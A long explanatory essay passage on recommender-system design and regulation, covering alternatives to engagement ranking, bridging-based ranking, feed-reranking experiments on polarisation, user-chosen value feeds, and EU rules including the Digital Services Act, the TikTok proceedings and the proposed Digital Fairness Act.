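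Suppose a man has asked for no political posts, and the platform adds some from the side he disagrees with because it thinks seeing varied views is good for him. By the endorsement test, it has overridden a preference he formed deliberately. A theorist who stresses reasons has more sympathy for the platform. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that long exposure to similar content makes people less able to question their certainties. But they also mention evidence that an explicit correction can backfire, and a man who resents a post is unlikely to weigh it fairly. Brison's requirement of a wide range of options does not establish that the platform is right either, since a person can have many options available without having to look at them all.

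The clash is rarer than it first appears, because users did not choose most narrow feeds. A user who replied to a few political quarrels never asked the system to stop showing her gardening posts, so putting them back overrides only the system's guess about her. Brown also suggests controls that would reveal such guesses, for example by telling users which group's favourite content they often engage with and asking if they want more of it. With these, House could have had both control and discovery.

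Some users have seen the alternatives and declined them. A platform can reasonably make variety the default, tell these users so and let them switch it off. If it keeps inserting the posts after they switch it off, it can't claim to do so for the sake of their autonomy. It may have other grounds. Bartmann notes that it seems to matter whether a system recommends crime novels or low-carbon transport, because the second affects other people. A society might similarly decide, for the health of public debate, that its citizens should see opposing views before an election, but it would have to show that the benefit is worth limiting what people can choose for themselves.

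## What could recommenders optimise instead of engagement?

A platform that wanted its users to see more opposing views, or fewer videos they later regret, would have to write that aim into its ranking score. Most proposals keep the weighted sum of predicted reactions and add terms to it:

score = engagement + a × predicted survey answer + b × quality + c × approval across groups + d × predicted return

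If a, b, c and d are all zero, this formula ranks posts by engagement alone. Suppose post A has an engagement score of 0.25 and post B, which people argue about, has 0.93. A model predicts that 80% of users would call A worth their time and 30% would say the same of B. If a, the weight on that prediction, is 1, B still ranks first, by 1.23 to 1.05. A overtakes B only when a exceeds 1.36. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by user satisfaction while giving satisfaction too little weight to change the ranking much.

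### Survey answers and quality scores

Platforms can survey only a few users about a few posts, so they train models to predict how everyone else would answer, much as they predict likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* used such surveys. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained around 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions are unreliable for any single post but can still improve a feed on average. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

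Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They also rarely give less than four out of five, so a "worth your time" rating does little to distinguish a decent post from an excellent one. YouTube has tried to solve this with a scale on which four of the five options were positive, the highest being "absolutely outstanding".

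A quality score is the same for every viewer, unlike a predicted survey answer. It may come from paid raters, a classifier or a rule of thumb, such as how many visitors a website gets from outside Facebook. YouTube predicts whether a video is sensationalist, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Such scores often conflict with engagement. In 2019 Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by its own measure.

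### Rewarding return instead of session length

A platform could also reward posts that make a user more likely to come back next week. One post among hundreds barely affects that, so companies use return visits mainly to choose the weights on the other signals used in ranking. Even this is difficult, because testing many sets of weights takes many large, long experiments, and past records don't separate the effects of the ranking from differences between users. Specialists at the workshop agreed that reactions that take effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for whether users return than quick ones.

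For someone who watches videos until two in the morning, whether she returns to the platform is probably a better target than session length, because a feed that wastes her evenings may eventually drive her away. But people also return to platforms they wish did not exist, because they fear missing out. Optimising for return also means optimising over a longer period, which lets a recommender raise its score more by changing what users want.

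### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on different sides both approve of. The best-documented example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the algorithm. The algorithm infers from the ratings who usually disagrees, so it needs no data on anyone's politics.

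*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for viewpoint. X labels a note helpful if i_n is at least 0.40.

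Suppose 80 raters have f = 1 and 20 have f = −1, and that μ + i_u is 0.3 for all of them. Everyone on the larger side rates note A helpful and no one on the smaller side does, while 80% of each side rate note B helpful. Both notes get 80 helpful ratings out of 100, so a simple vote would tie. In the bridging model, A's ratings fit i_n = 0.2 and f_n = 0.5, which predicts 1 for the larger side and 0 for the smaller. B's ratings fit i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0, which predicts 0.8 for everyone. Only B's i_n is high enough to pass the threshold.

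The real system also penalises large values, to avoid reading too much into a few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the penalty works as if every note started with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. The penalty is also five times as heavy on i_n as on the viewpoint terms, so the model tends to attribute one-sided support to bias. As a result, one more favourable rating from someone on the note's side can lower its score.

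*Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X places raters and notes on a single scale, though X expects to add more as its data grow. One scale may suit a two-party country, but it could miss a second division, such as one over religion or language. The algorithm also selects for agreement rather than truth, so it will not publish an accurate correction that one side refuses to accept.

Community Notes decides only which notes to attach to posts. To rank a feed, a platform would need to know how each group reacts to ordinary posts, and could then score each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. A post that scores 5 with Democrats and 1 with Republicans would get 1, and so rank below a post that scores 3 with both. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments which engaged a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality, with less bullying and more respectful language.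 Such a ranking could also bury unpopular minority causes, which may have few supporters in either group when they start.

### Turning partisan hostility down, and up

Another option is to lower the score of content thought to be harmful. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned a social-science measure of anti-democratic attitudes into a ranking objective. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on X during the 2024 American presidential campaign, without the company's help. The figures here come from an earlier version of that paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

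The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then for a week either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them. Each version had its own control group.

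| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All the effects on feelings are statistically significant, though the first effect on warmth is only just so, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects on warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. Three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured how long the change in warmth lasted.

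Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in their control group. The experiment was too small to rule out a real drop of this size, about a sixth, which would worry any platform. The Decoder, however, reports in its news article *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* that participants shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

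### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A larger experiment compared several alternatives directly. For Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 9,386 American adults used a browser extension that changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers chose three of the five rankers through a competition and added two of their own:

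- *Uprank Bridging* scored posts and comments by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* used the same average but subtracted points for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar features.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
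- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The researchers registered ten outcomes in advance: affective polarisation, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, empathy with the other party, news knowledge, well-being, negative emotions, meaningful connections, experiences on the platforms, and platform use. They later merged connections and experiences into one index.

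When the researchers pooled the rankers, three measures changed significantly: polarisation, which fell by 0.027 standard deviations; the experience index, which fell by 0.038; and time on each platform. Asterisks in the table mark effects significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
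| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The fall in polarisation is very small and would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, from a base of about 40, and that change is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare it to undoing two and a half years of rising polarisation, but that comparison reflects how slowly polarisation rises as much as the effect of the rankers. But all five estimates are in the same direction, and trust in other people,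 a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The evidence that users' experience got worse is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. After a strict correction for this, the drop in the experience index would remain significant, but the drop in polarisation would not. The index is based on whether people said they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something bad for the world or been negatively affected by something. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of the drop in the index, perhaps because news is often grim and few people enjoy having their assumptions contradicted. *Add News* also did not improve news knowledge.

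The ranker closest to bridging in its original sense, *Diverse Approval*, had the smallest effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about a sixth. This is weak evidence against bridging, because the ranker relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, which the researchers did not systematically check against real people. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did better than the version without penalties, but the difference was not significant.

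Stray and colleagues present the pooled times as averages over all five rankers, but they almost exactly match the paper's results for the two *Uprank* rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The gain on X may therefore be smaller than the pooled figure. The number of likes, shares and other actions also rose on X and fell on Facebook, with no significant change overall.

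Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 3,739 answered the final survey, although dropouts did not differ detectably between the groups. The extension also worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because friends would then share calmer posts and creators would have a reason to write them. But creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores highly. After Facebook began to reward comments, some publishers and parties learned to provoke them, and a compassion score might attract fake personal stories.

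### Feeds ranked by values the user picks

In both experiments, researchers chose the definition of good content. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) instead let users choose from a library of 78 values. To build it, they started with 145 values from six existing lists, including the one that Stray, Halevy and colleagues drew up for recommenders, then removed those a model could not detect in a single post and merged those that overlapped.

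A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 to 2, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The post's score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight. If a user gives wisdom a weight of 1 and cheerfulness 0.6, a very wise but gloomy post scores 2. A very cheerful post with a little wisdom scores 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 and ranks higher.

Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried the extension on their own X feeds, and ten preferred the full library to a single list. In a second study, 257 people adjusted their feeds for ten minutes. On average, those with the full library gave the highest weight to "cheerful" (0.47) and also favoured usefulness, wisdom and quality. They wanted less spam and less "adherence to norms".

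Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, reranked X feeds using 19 values from cross-cultural psychology, arranged to show which ones conflict. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell a feed ranked by their chosen values from X's own ranking without being told which was which. This became harder as they combined more values, because a feed ranked by eight values at once has no obvious character. The value ranking and the engagement ranking put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

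These studies show that the method is feasible and that people like having the choice, but not that anyone is better off after a month. A post that expresses wisdom may be wrong, and a stream of cheerful posts could make a lonely reader feel worse. Some values also apply only to a feed as a whole. Kolluri and colleagues had to drop "diversity of content" because no single post can be diverse.

### Do people use the controls?

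People rarely use the settings they already have. On most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of users touched any ranking control apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter estimated that between 1% and 10% of users had switched off the algorithmic feed. One company raised the use of a control tenfold by making it more prominent, but defaults matter far more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, whereas 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

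A "not interested" button can affect a feed by giving the system information about one user and by adding to the data from which it learns what people in general dislike. The evidence for the second effect is better. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used such negative feedback to predict which posts people would dislike and ranked those lower. Survey ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%, even though negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. However, organised groups can use the same buttons to push a rival's posts down the ranking.

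The person who pressed the button may notice much less of an effect. Some of the people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed said the effect did not last, and one complained that after a wrong turn you "wind back up in that same topic space". A dozen interviews can't show how common this is, but one would expect it from a system that weighs a few presses against thousands of views.

Users have more control when they can replace the ranking than when they can only press a button. On Bluesky, a social network similar to X, people can subscribe to feeds that others have built, and tools such as SkyFeed and Graze help them build their own. A feed might show only posts about birds, newest first, or rank posts with a model as complex as X's. Mastodon users can instead join a server whose rules suit them.

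A chosen feed's author therefore picks its posts as well as their order. *Alexandria* can only reorder batches of about 70 posts that X has already selected for engagement, so a user who wants gardening posts will not get them if X has left them out. A Bluesky feed could include them, but its subscribers have to trust its author, who may be a hobbyist who loses interest or someone campaigning for a cause. If people treat feeds like other settings, most will stay with the first one they see.

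### Who should choose the values?

Letting users choose which values a recommender optimises respects their autonomy, but their choices depend on the options they are given. In Kolluri and colleagues' study, people who could choose only from a short list of values gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those who had the full library gave it 0.07 and seemed to prefer more specific values such as compassion. Whoever writes the list therefore has some influence over the result. Users also choose mainly for themselves, although their feeds can affect other people. For example, the technique that Piccardi and colleagues used to reduce partisan hostility would work just as well for someone who wanted to increase it.

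Experts can consider those effects, and others can criticise their definitions. The eight features in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment came from earlier research on threats to democracy, but someone can oppose bipartisan compromise on abortion out of principle and still be a good democrat. Requiring a post to have four of the features makes such mistakes less likely. However, a company or government could use the same method with a worse list, a danger that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge.

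Platforms can also present expert judgement as user choice. Facebook asked people whether posts were "good for the world", and former employees say the company picked that question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. The workshop report describes a possible technique in which a platform tries different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial decision to demote content. Demoting the content may be a good idea, but the users who answered the survey did not really make that decision.

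A citizen panel, in which ordinary people hear the arguments and decide on behalf of everyone, would avoid some of this. Its members could weigh effects on others and give reasons. Edelman and colleagues think preference data lack reasons, because a ranking shows only that one group puts free speech above moderation and another does the reverse. However, they note that democratic feedback takes years while technology changes quickly. X changed the weight of "not interested" at least four times between August and December 2026, which is too often for any panel to keep up. A panel could instead set an aim, such as fewer threats against politicians, and check the results once a year. The panel's majority could still outvote minorities. In Kolluri and colleagues' study, users with the full library gave adherence to norms a negative weight on average, although only 41% of them ranked it down.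 A panel that adopted that average could give religious traditionalists a feed they dislike.

Companies usually decide what their recommenders optimise, but it seems sensible to divide that decision. Users can reasonably have the last word on how much humour or football they see. Whether a ranking should reward abuse also affects the people being abused, so that decision needs a procedure that gives them a say.

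### What the alternatives cost

Platforms resist other objectives because they expect to lose engagement, but whether engagement falls or rises, and by how much, depends on the change and on when the effect is measured.

| Change | Effect on use | After |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: mostly chronological feed (2018) | Time −3%, still falling | 10 days |
| Twitter: chronological feed (from 2016) | About 38% fewer posts seen a day | Several years |
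| YouTube: tabloid-style videos ranked lower | Viewing time −0.5% | 3 weeks |
| The same YouTube change | Viewing time above the comparison group | 3 months |
| Facebook: most quality terms removed | Posts seen +0.4% | 1 month |
| The same Facebook change | Overall activity lower | 2 years |

Dropping predicted engagement from the ranking altogether causes a lasting fall in use. Adding quality terms reduces use a little at first but seems to make up the loss later, presumably because people tire of clickbait. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before approving it. Tests that short would have led YouTube to reject a change that increased viewing and Facebook to approve one that reduced it. For a company with Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion, a change of half a per cent in use would be worth about $430 million a year if income moved in line with use. A manager whose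 bonus depends on this quarter's figures has good reason not to wait for a loss to be made up.

Longer tests would remove that obstacle for quality. They might also remove it for survey answers, since several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention. They would not remove it for polarisation. By the final survey of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants had used the new rankings for three to four months, long enough for most habits to settle. By then, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had cut time on Facebook by about 7% and on Reddit by 12%, but had raised it on X by 16%. Across all three platforms, the change in time spent was indistinguishable from zero.

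A single owner of all three sites might hardly notice the difference, but Facebook and Reddit would each lose users' time, and no advertiser pays them to make the country slightly less polarised. X's apparent gain is harder to explain. Stray and colleagues suggest that its original ranking may not have been very good at holding attention. If so, X could have had both a less hostile feed and more use, but commercial pressure alone had not led it to make the change.

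## What does European law require of recommender systems?

The European Union's main law on recommenders is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. It requires platforms to explain their ranking, avoid deceptive design and protect minors. The largest must also look for harm that their systems could cause and try to reduce it. The DSA does not prescribe what a recommender should optimise, so X may lawfully give a reply ten times the weight of a like. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed two more laws that deal with addictive design, but neither is in force.

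### What the DSA covers

Article 3 of the Digital Services Act defines a recommender system as a fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information or to determine its order or prominence. The definition covers search results, newest-first feeds and feeds ranked by a neural network, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by switching to a simpler algorithm.

The definition is narrower than it looks, because an "online platform" is a service that stores what its users supply and makes it available to the public. TikTok, online marketplaces and holiday-rental sites qualify. A streaming service that licenses its own catalogue generally does not, so these rules do not cover its ten-second autoplay countdown.

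The smallest companies are exempt from most of the duties. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (about a tenth of its population) count as "very large" and have extra duties.

| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users |
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main ranking criteria and make any alternatives easy to select |
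| 28 | Online platforms open to minors | Protect minors' privacy, safety and security |
| 34 | Very large services | Assess systemic risks at least once a year |
| 35 | Very large services | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | Very large services | Offer at least one option without profiling for each recommender |

### From explanation to choice

Article 27 requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. It does not have to publish numerical weights, so a user might learn that replies count for more than likes, but not that a predicted reply counts 27 times as much, as it did on Twitter in 2023. The explanation also covers the system as a whole rather than each recommendation. If Farah, the woman in Brown's example, had read that location was one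 of the criteria, she still would not have known that she saw those posts because she lived in Whitechapel. Article 27 therefore falls well short of Bartmann's demand that people be able to identify the reason behind a recommendation.

In a chapter of the book edited by Genovesi and colleagues, the legal scholar Christoph Busch describes European law moving from algorithmic transparency to algorithmic choice. EU laws from 2019 already required platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria to the businesses that sell through them and to consumers. Disclosure can help a host whose room nobody books, because she can find out what raises a listing's rank and adapt hers. It is less useful to someone who learns that a feed ranks by predicted engagement but has no other feed to switch to.

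Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer users recommendations that are not based on profiling. Profiling, in EU data protection law, means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their interests. Without it, TikTok shows videos that are popular locally and around the world, while Facebook can show the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Article 38 does not say what a platform should use instead of profiling. A list of the videos that held users' attention longest overall would comply, although it would still reward viewing time.

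The feed without profiling that Article 38 requires platforms to offer is not necessarily better. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's chronological feed was more civil than its ranked feed but contained more untrustworthy content, and switching off X's algorithm did not detectably change people's opinions. The main argument for Article 38 is that it gives users control.

A choice of feed gives users little control if the platform keeps undoing it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to a court in Amsterdam that Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. In an interim ruling in October 2025, the court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice and make the option easier to find. It regarded the automatic return as a prohibited dark pattern, meaning a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make.

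China introduced a similar right earlier and applied it more widely. Since March 2022, its rules on algorithmic recommendation have required providers of any size to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags that a service uses to describe them, so someone could remove "weight loss" from her profile without giving up personalisation. Together, these provisions give users more formal control over personalisation than the DSA guarantees. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction, but they give the state more control than the DSA does over what recommenders promote, because providers must promote "mainstream" values.

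Both laws leave the platform to build the alternative itself and do not require it to accept rankings from independent services, such as the middleware Fukuyama has proposed.

### Deceptive interfaces

Article 25 of the DSA forbids platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The DSA does not define manipulation. The word "otherwise" seems to make a definition less important, because a regulator could object to a design that impairs users' decisions without deciding whether it was covert or intended.

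It is less clear whether Article 25 applies to ranking. The DSA defines an interface as any software, including an app, and this definition could cover the system that orders posts. But the examples in its preamble are choices presented in a biased way, repeated requests to reconsider, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. These examples concern buttons and menus rather than the selection of posts.

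Article 25 also excludes anything that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. Under consumer law, a false "one room left" notice is a misleading commercial practice, and so is a high search ranking that a hotel has secretly paid for. Both were already illegal, and because of the exclusion, Article 25 applies to fairly little on a booking site.

The Commission has used it, though. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, partly because X sold the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts. The Commission thought this deceived users about who was behind an account. This final decision did not concern how X ranks posts.

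### Minors and systemic risks

Article 28 is so general that platforms could reasonably wonder what it required. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on it. Among other measures, they recommend making minors' accounts private by default, adapting recommenders to reduce exposure to harmful content, and turning off, by default, features that can contribute to excessive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines are not legally binding, so a platform may choose other measures if it can show that they protect minors well enough.

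Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence.

The assessment must consider how the recommender's design affects these risks and cover both past and foreseeable effects. A company therefore cannot dismiss a risk to a small group of vulnerable teenagers just because the average user is unharmed.

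Under Article 35, the company then has to reduce the risks it finds, for instance by testing and adapting its recommender. It chooses the measures, although auditors check its work and approved researchers can ask for data. The measures must be "proportionate", which is hard to judge. For example, the DSA does not specify whether a company must make a change that would halve the number of sad videos shown to depressed teenagers but reduce everyone's use of the app by 3%. Such questions will probably be answered case by case, and the proceedings against TikTok are the most important so far.

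### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok under the DSA in February 2024. In such investigations, it can issue preliminary findings, which explain why it thinks a company has broken the law. The company can then examine the evidence, reply, and offer changes before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law and whether to fine it. As of early December 2026, the Commission's findings about TikTok's addictive design and its "For You" feed are both preliminary.

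A separate case, about the TikTok Lite app, did end in a decision. The app gave users points for activities such as watching videos and liking posts, and let them exchange the points for rewards. After the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and promised not to bring it back. The Commission made that promise legally binding in August. It did not have to prove that the programme was addictive, and TikTok did not pay a fine.

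#### Addictive design

Galissaire reports that the Commission's preliminary findings of February 2026 cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender system in TikTok's main app. The Commission thought TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender.

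In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, screen-time limits were hard to override and most participants kept them, which suggests that a better screen-time tool could help. A reminder that disappears with one tap offers much less protection to someone who already knows she should stop.

#### The "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued further preliminary findings, on the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, explains that the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults. It objects to both TikTok's assessment of the risk and TikTok's measures against it.

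TikTok already has a "not interested" button, but the Commission found such measures ineffective in reducing how often the feed recommends harmful content. It wants three changes, which Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, lists:

- give more weight to users' explicit preferences
- stop relying on viewing time to recommend content
- make the user controls more accessible.

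Ending a feed's reliance on viewing time would be an unusually direct intervention in its ranking formula. Suppose the feed scores each video by adding 10 times the probability of a like to 0.1 for each second of expected viewing. A woman who feels low has a 2% chance of liking a sad video but would watch it for 30 seconds, so it scores 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2. She has a 15% chance of liking a baking video and would watch it for 12 seconds, so it scores 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 and ranks below the sad one. Without viewing time, the sad video scores 0.2 and the baking video 1.5, so the baking video ranks first.

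But removing viewing time from the score might not be enough, because a model can also use her viewing history to predict what she will like. If people who watch sad videos to the end tend to like similar ones, her past viewing would still bring her more of them. To stop relying on viewing time altogether, TikTok would have to remove it from the model's inputs as well as from the score.

Giving more weight to fairly explicit signals such as likes would not protect someone who likes distressing videos. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, complained that the algorithm serves more of the same whenever a user "scrolls or likes a video". A girl with an eating disorder may like dozens of weight-loss videos, and giving more weight to those likes could lead TikTok to show her even more, unless it also limits how many it shows in a row.

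The change would also have a drawback for other users. Many people watch hundreds of short videos and rarely press anything, so the system would have much less evidence of their interests and would probably take longer to find, say, the pottery videos that one of them enjoys. But a system that learns more slowly would also take longer to fill a teenager's feed with sad videos, which took 15 to 20 minutes in Amnesty's test.

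#### TikTok's reply and the possible fine

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how its platform works. It also said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. That defence depends on whether using the controls changes the feed, so a count of the available settings would not answer the Commission's complaint. TikTok could support its defence by publishing a randomised test of how often the feed shows sad videos to people who have pressed "not interested" and to similar people who have not.

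The Commission's evidence also has a gap, because Amnesty's tests cannot show how many real teenagers receive such feeds or how much harm the feeds do. Under the DSA, the Commission need only show that TikTok inadequately assessed or reduced a foreseeable risk, not that it caused a particular child's depression. But to justify removing viewing time, the Commission should be able to explain why a milder measure, such as capping the number of sad videos, would not work.

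If the European Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with Facebook's 2020 revenue of $86 billion, the maximum would be about $5.2 billion. If such a company earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe and expected a new ranking to reduce its European revenue by 3%, it would expect to lose about $645 million a year. The maximum fine would equal eight years of that loss, because the fine is based on worldwide revenue while the company could limit the change to Europe. An actual fine may be far below the maximum, as X's probably was.

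Enforcement may also take a long time. The Commission fined X about 17 months after issuing its preliminary findings. At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in summer 2027 and on the "For You" feed in spring 2028. TikTok could then challenge either decision in court.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), this proposal and another, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which predates the attention economy, according to the proposal's explanatory memorandum (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

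An EU directive needs a national law in each member state, whereas a regulation applies directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that enforcement is the main reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, because the Commission can only enforce rules that apply directly. National authorities currently enforce consumer law, but with a companion law on enforcement, the Commission could itself investigate infringements across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

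#### Article 10: manipulative interfaces

Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the scope is wider. It would apply to every business that deals with consumers online, including streaming services, without the DSA's exclusion for practices that consumer law covers.

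The proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Staying for another video on a free feed would then count as "economic behaviour" in much the same way as buying a mascara, even if the viewer buys nothing. This would close a gap in Grisse's account of manipulation, which covers a weight-loss feed only once it leads to a purchase or other contract.

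An annex lists ten deceptive practices that would be illegal in all circumstances. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), they include fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An authority would only have to show that a company used one of these practices, not that it distorted anybody's behaviour. The Commission could add to the list without a new law, which would help regulators keep up with designers, but Domínguez de Olazábal expects a dispute over whether the legislature should decide such important bans.

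#### Article 17: an off switch

Article 17 treats autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. It would not ban them for adults, but companies would mostly have to let people turn them off. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and explains that the AI rule concerns systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep someone talking.

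These features are separate from the ranking. If a woman switches off autoplay and endless scrolling, the recommender may still choose her next video by predicted watch time, but she would have to decide more often whether to go on. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the unwanted part of a session lasts nine items on average if each item has a 0.9 chance of leading her to the next without a decision, and one item if that chance is 0.5. Switching these features off could therefore help a user considerably, even if the ranking stays the same.

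The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the whole act would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. 张 reports that companies would spend €678 million a year to comply, about a twentieth as much. Most of the act concerns matters other than recommenders, such as subscriptions, influencers and prices, so the estimate is not evidence that Article 17 itself is worthwhile. The cost figure seems to leave out the advertising income that platforms would lose if people watched less.

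#### Who counts as vulnerable

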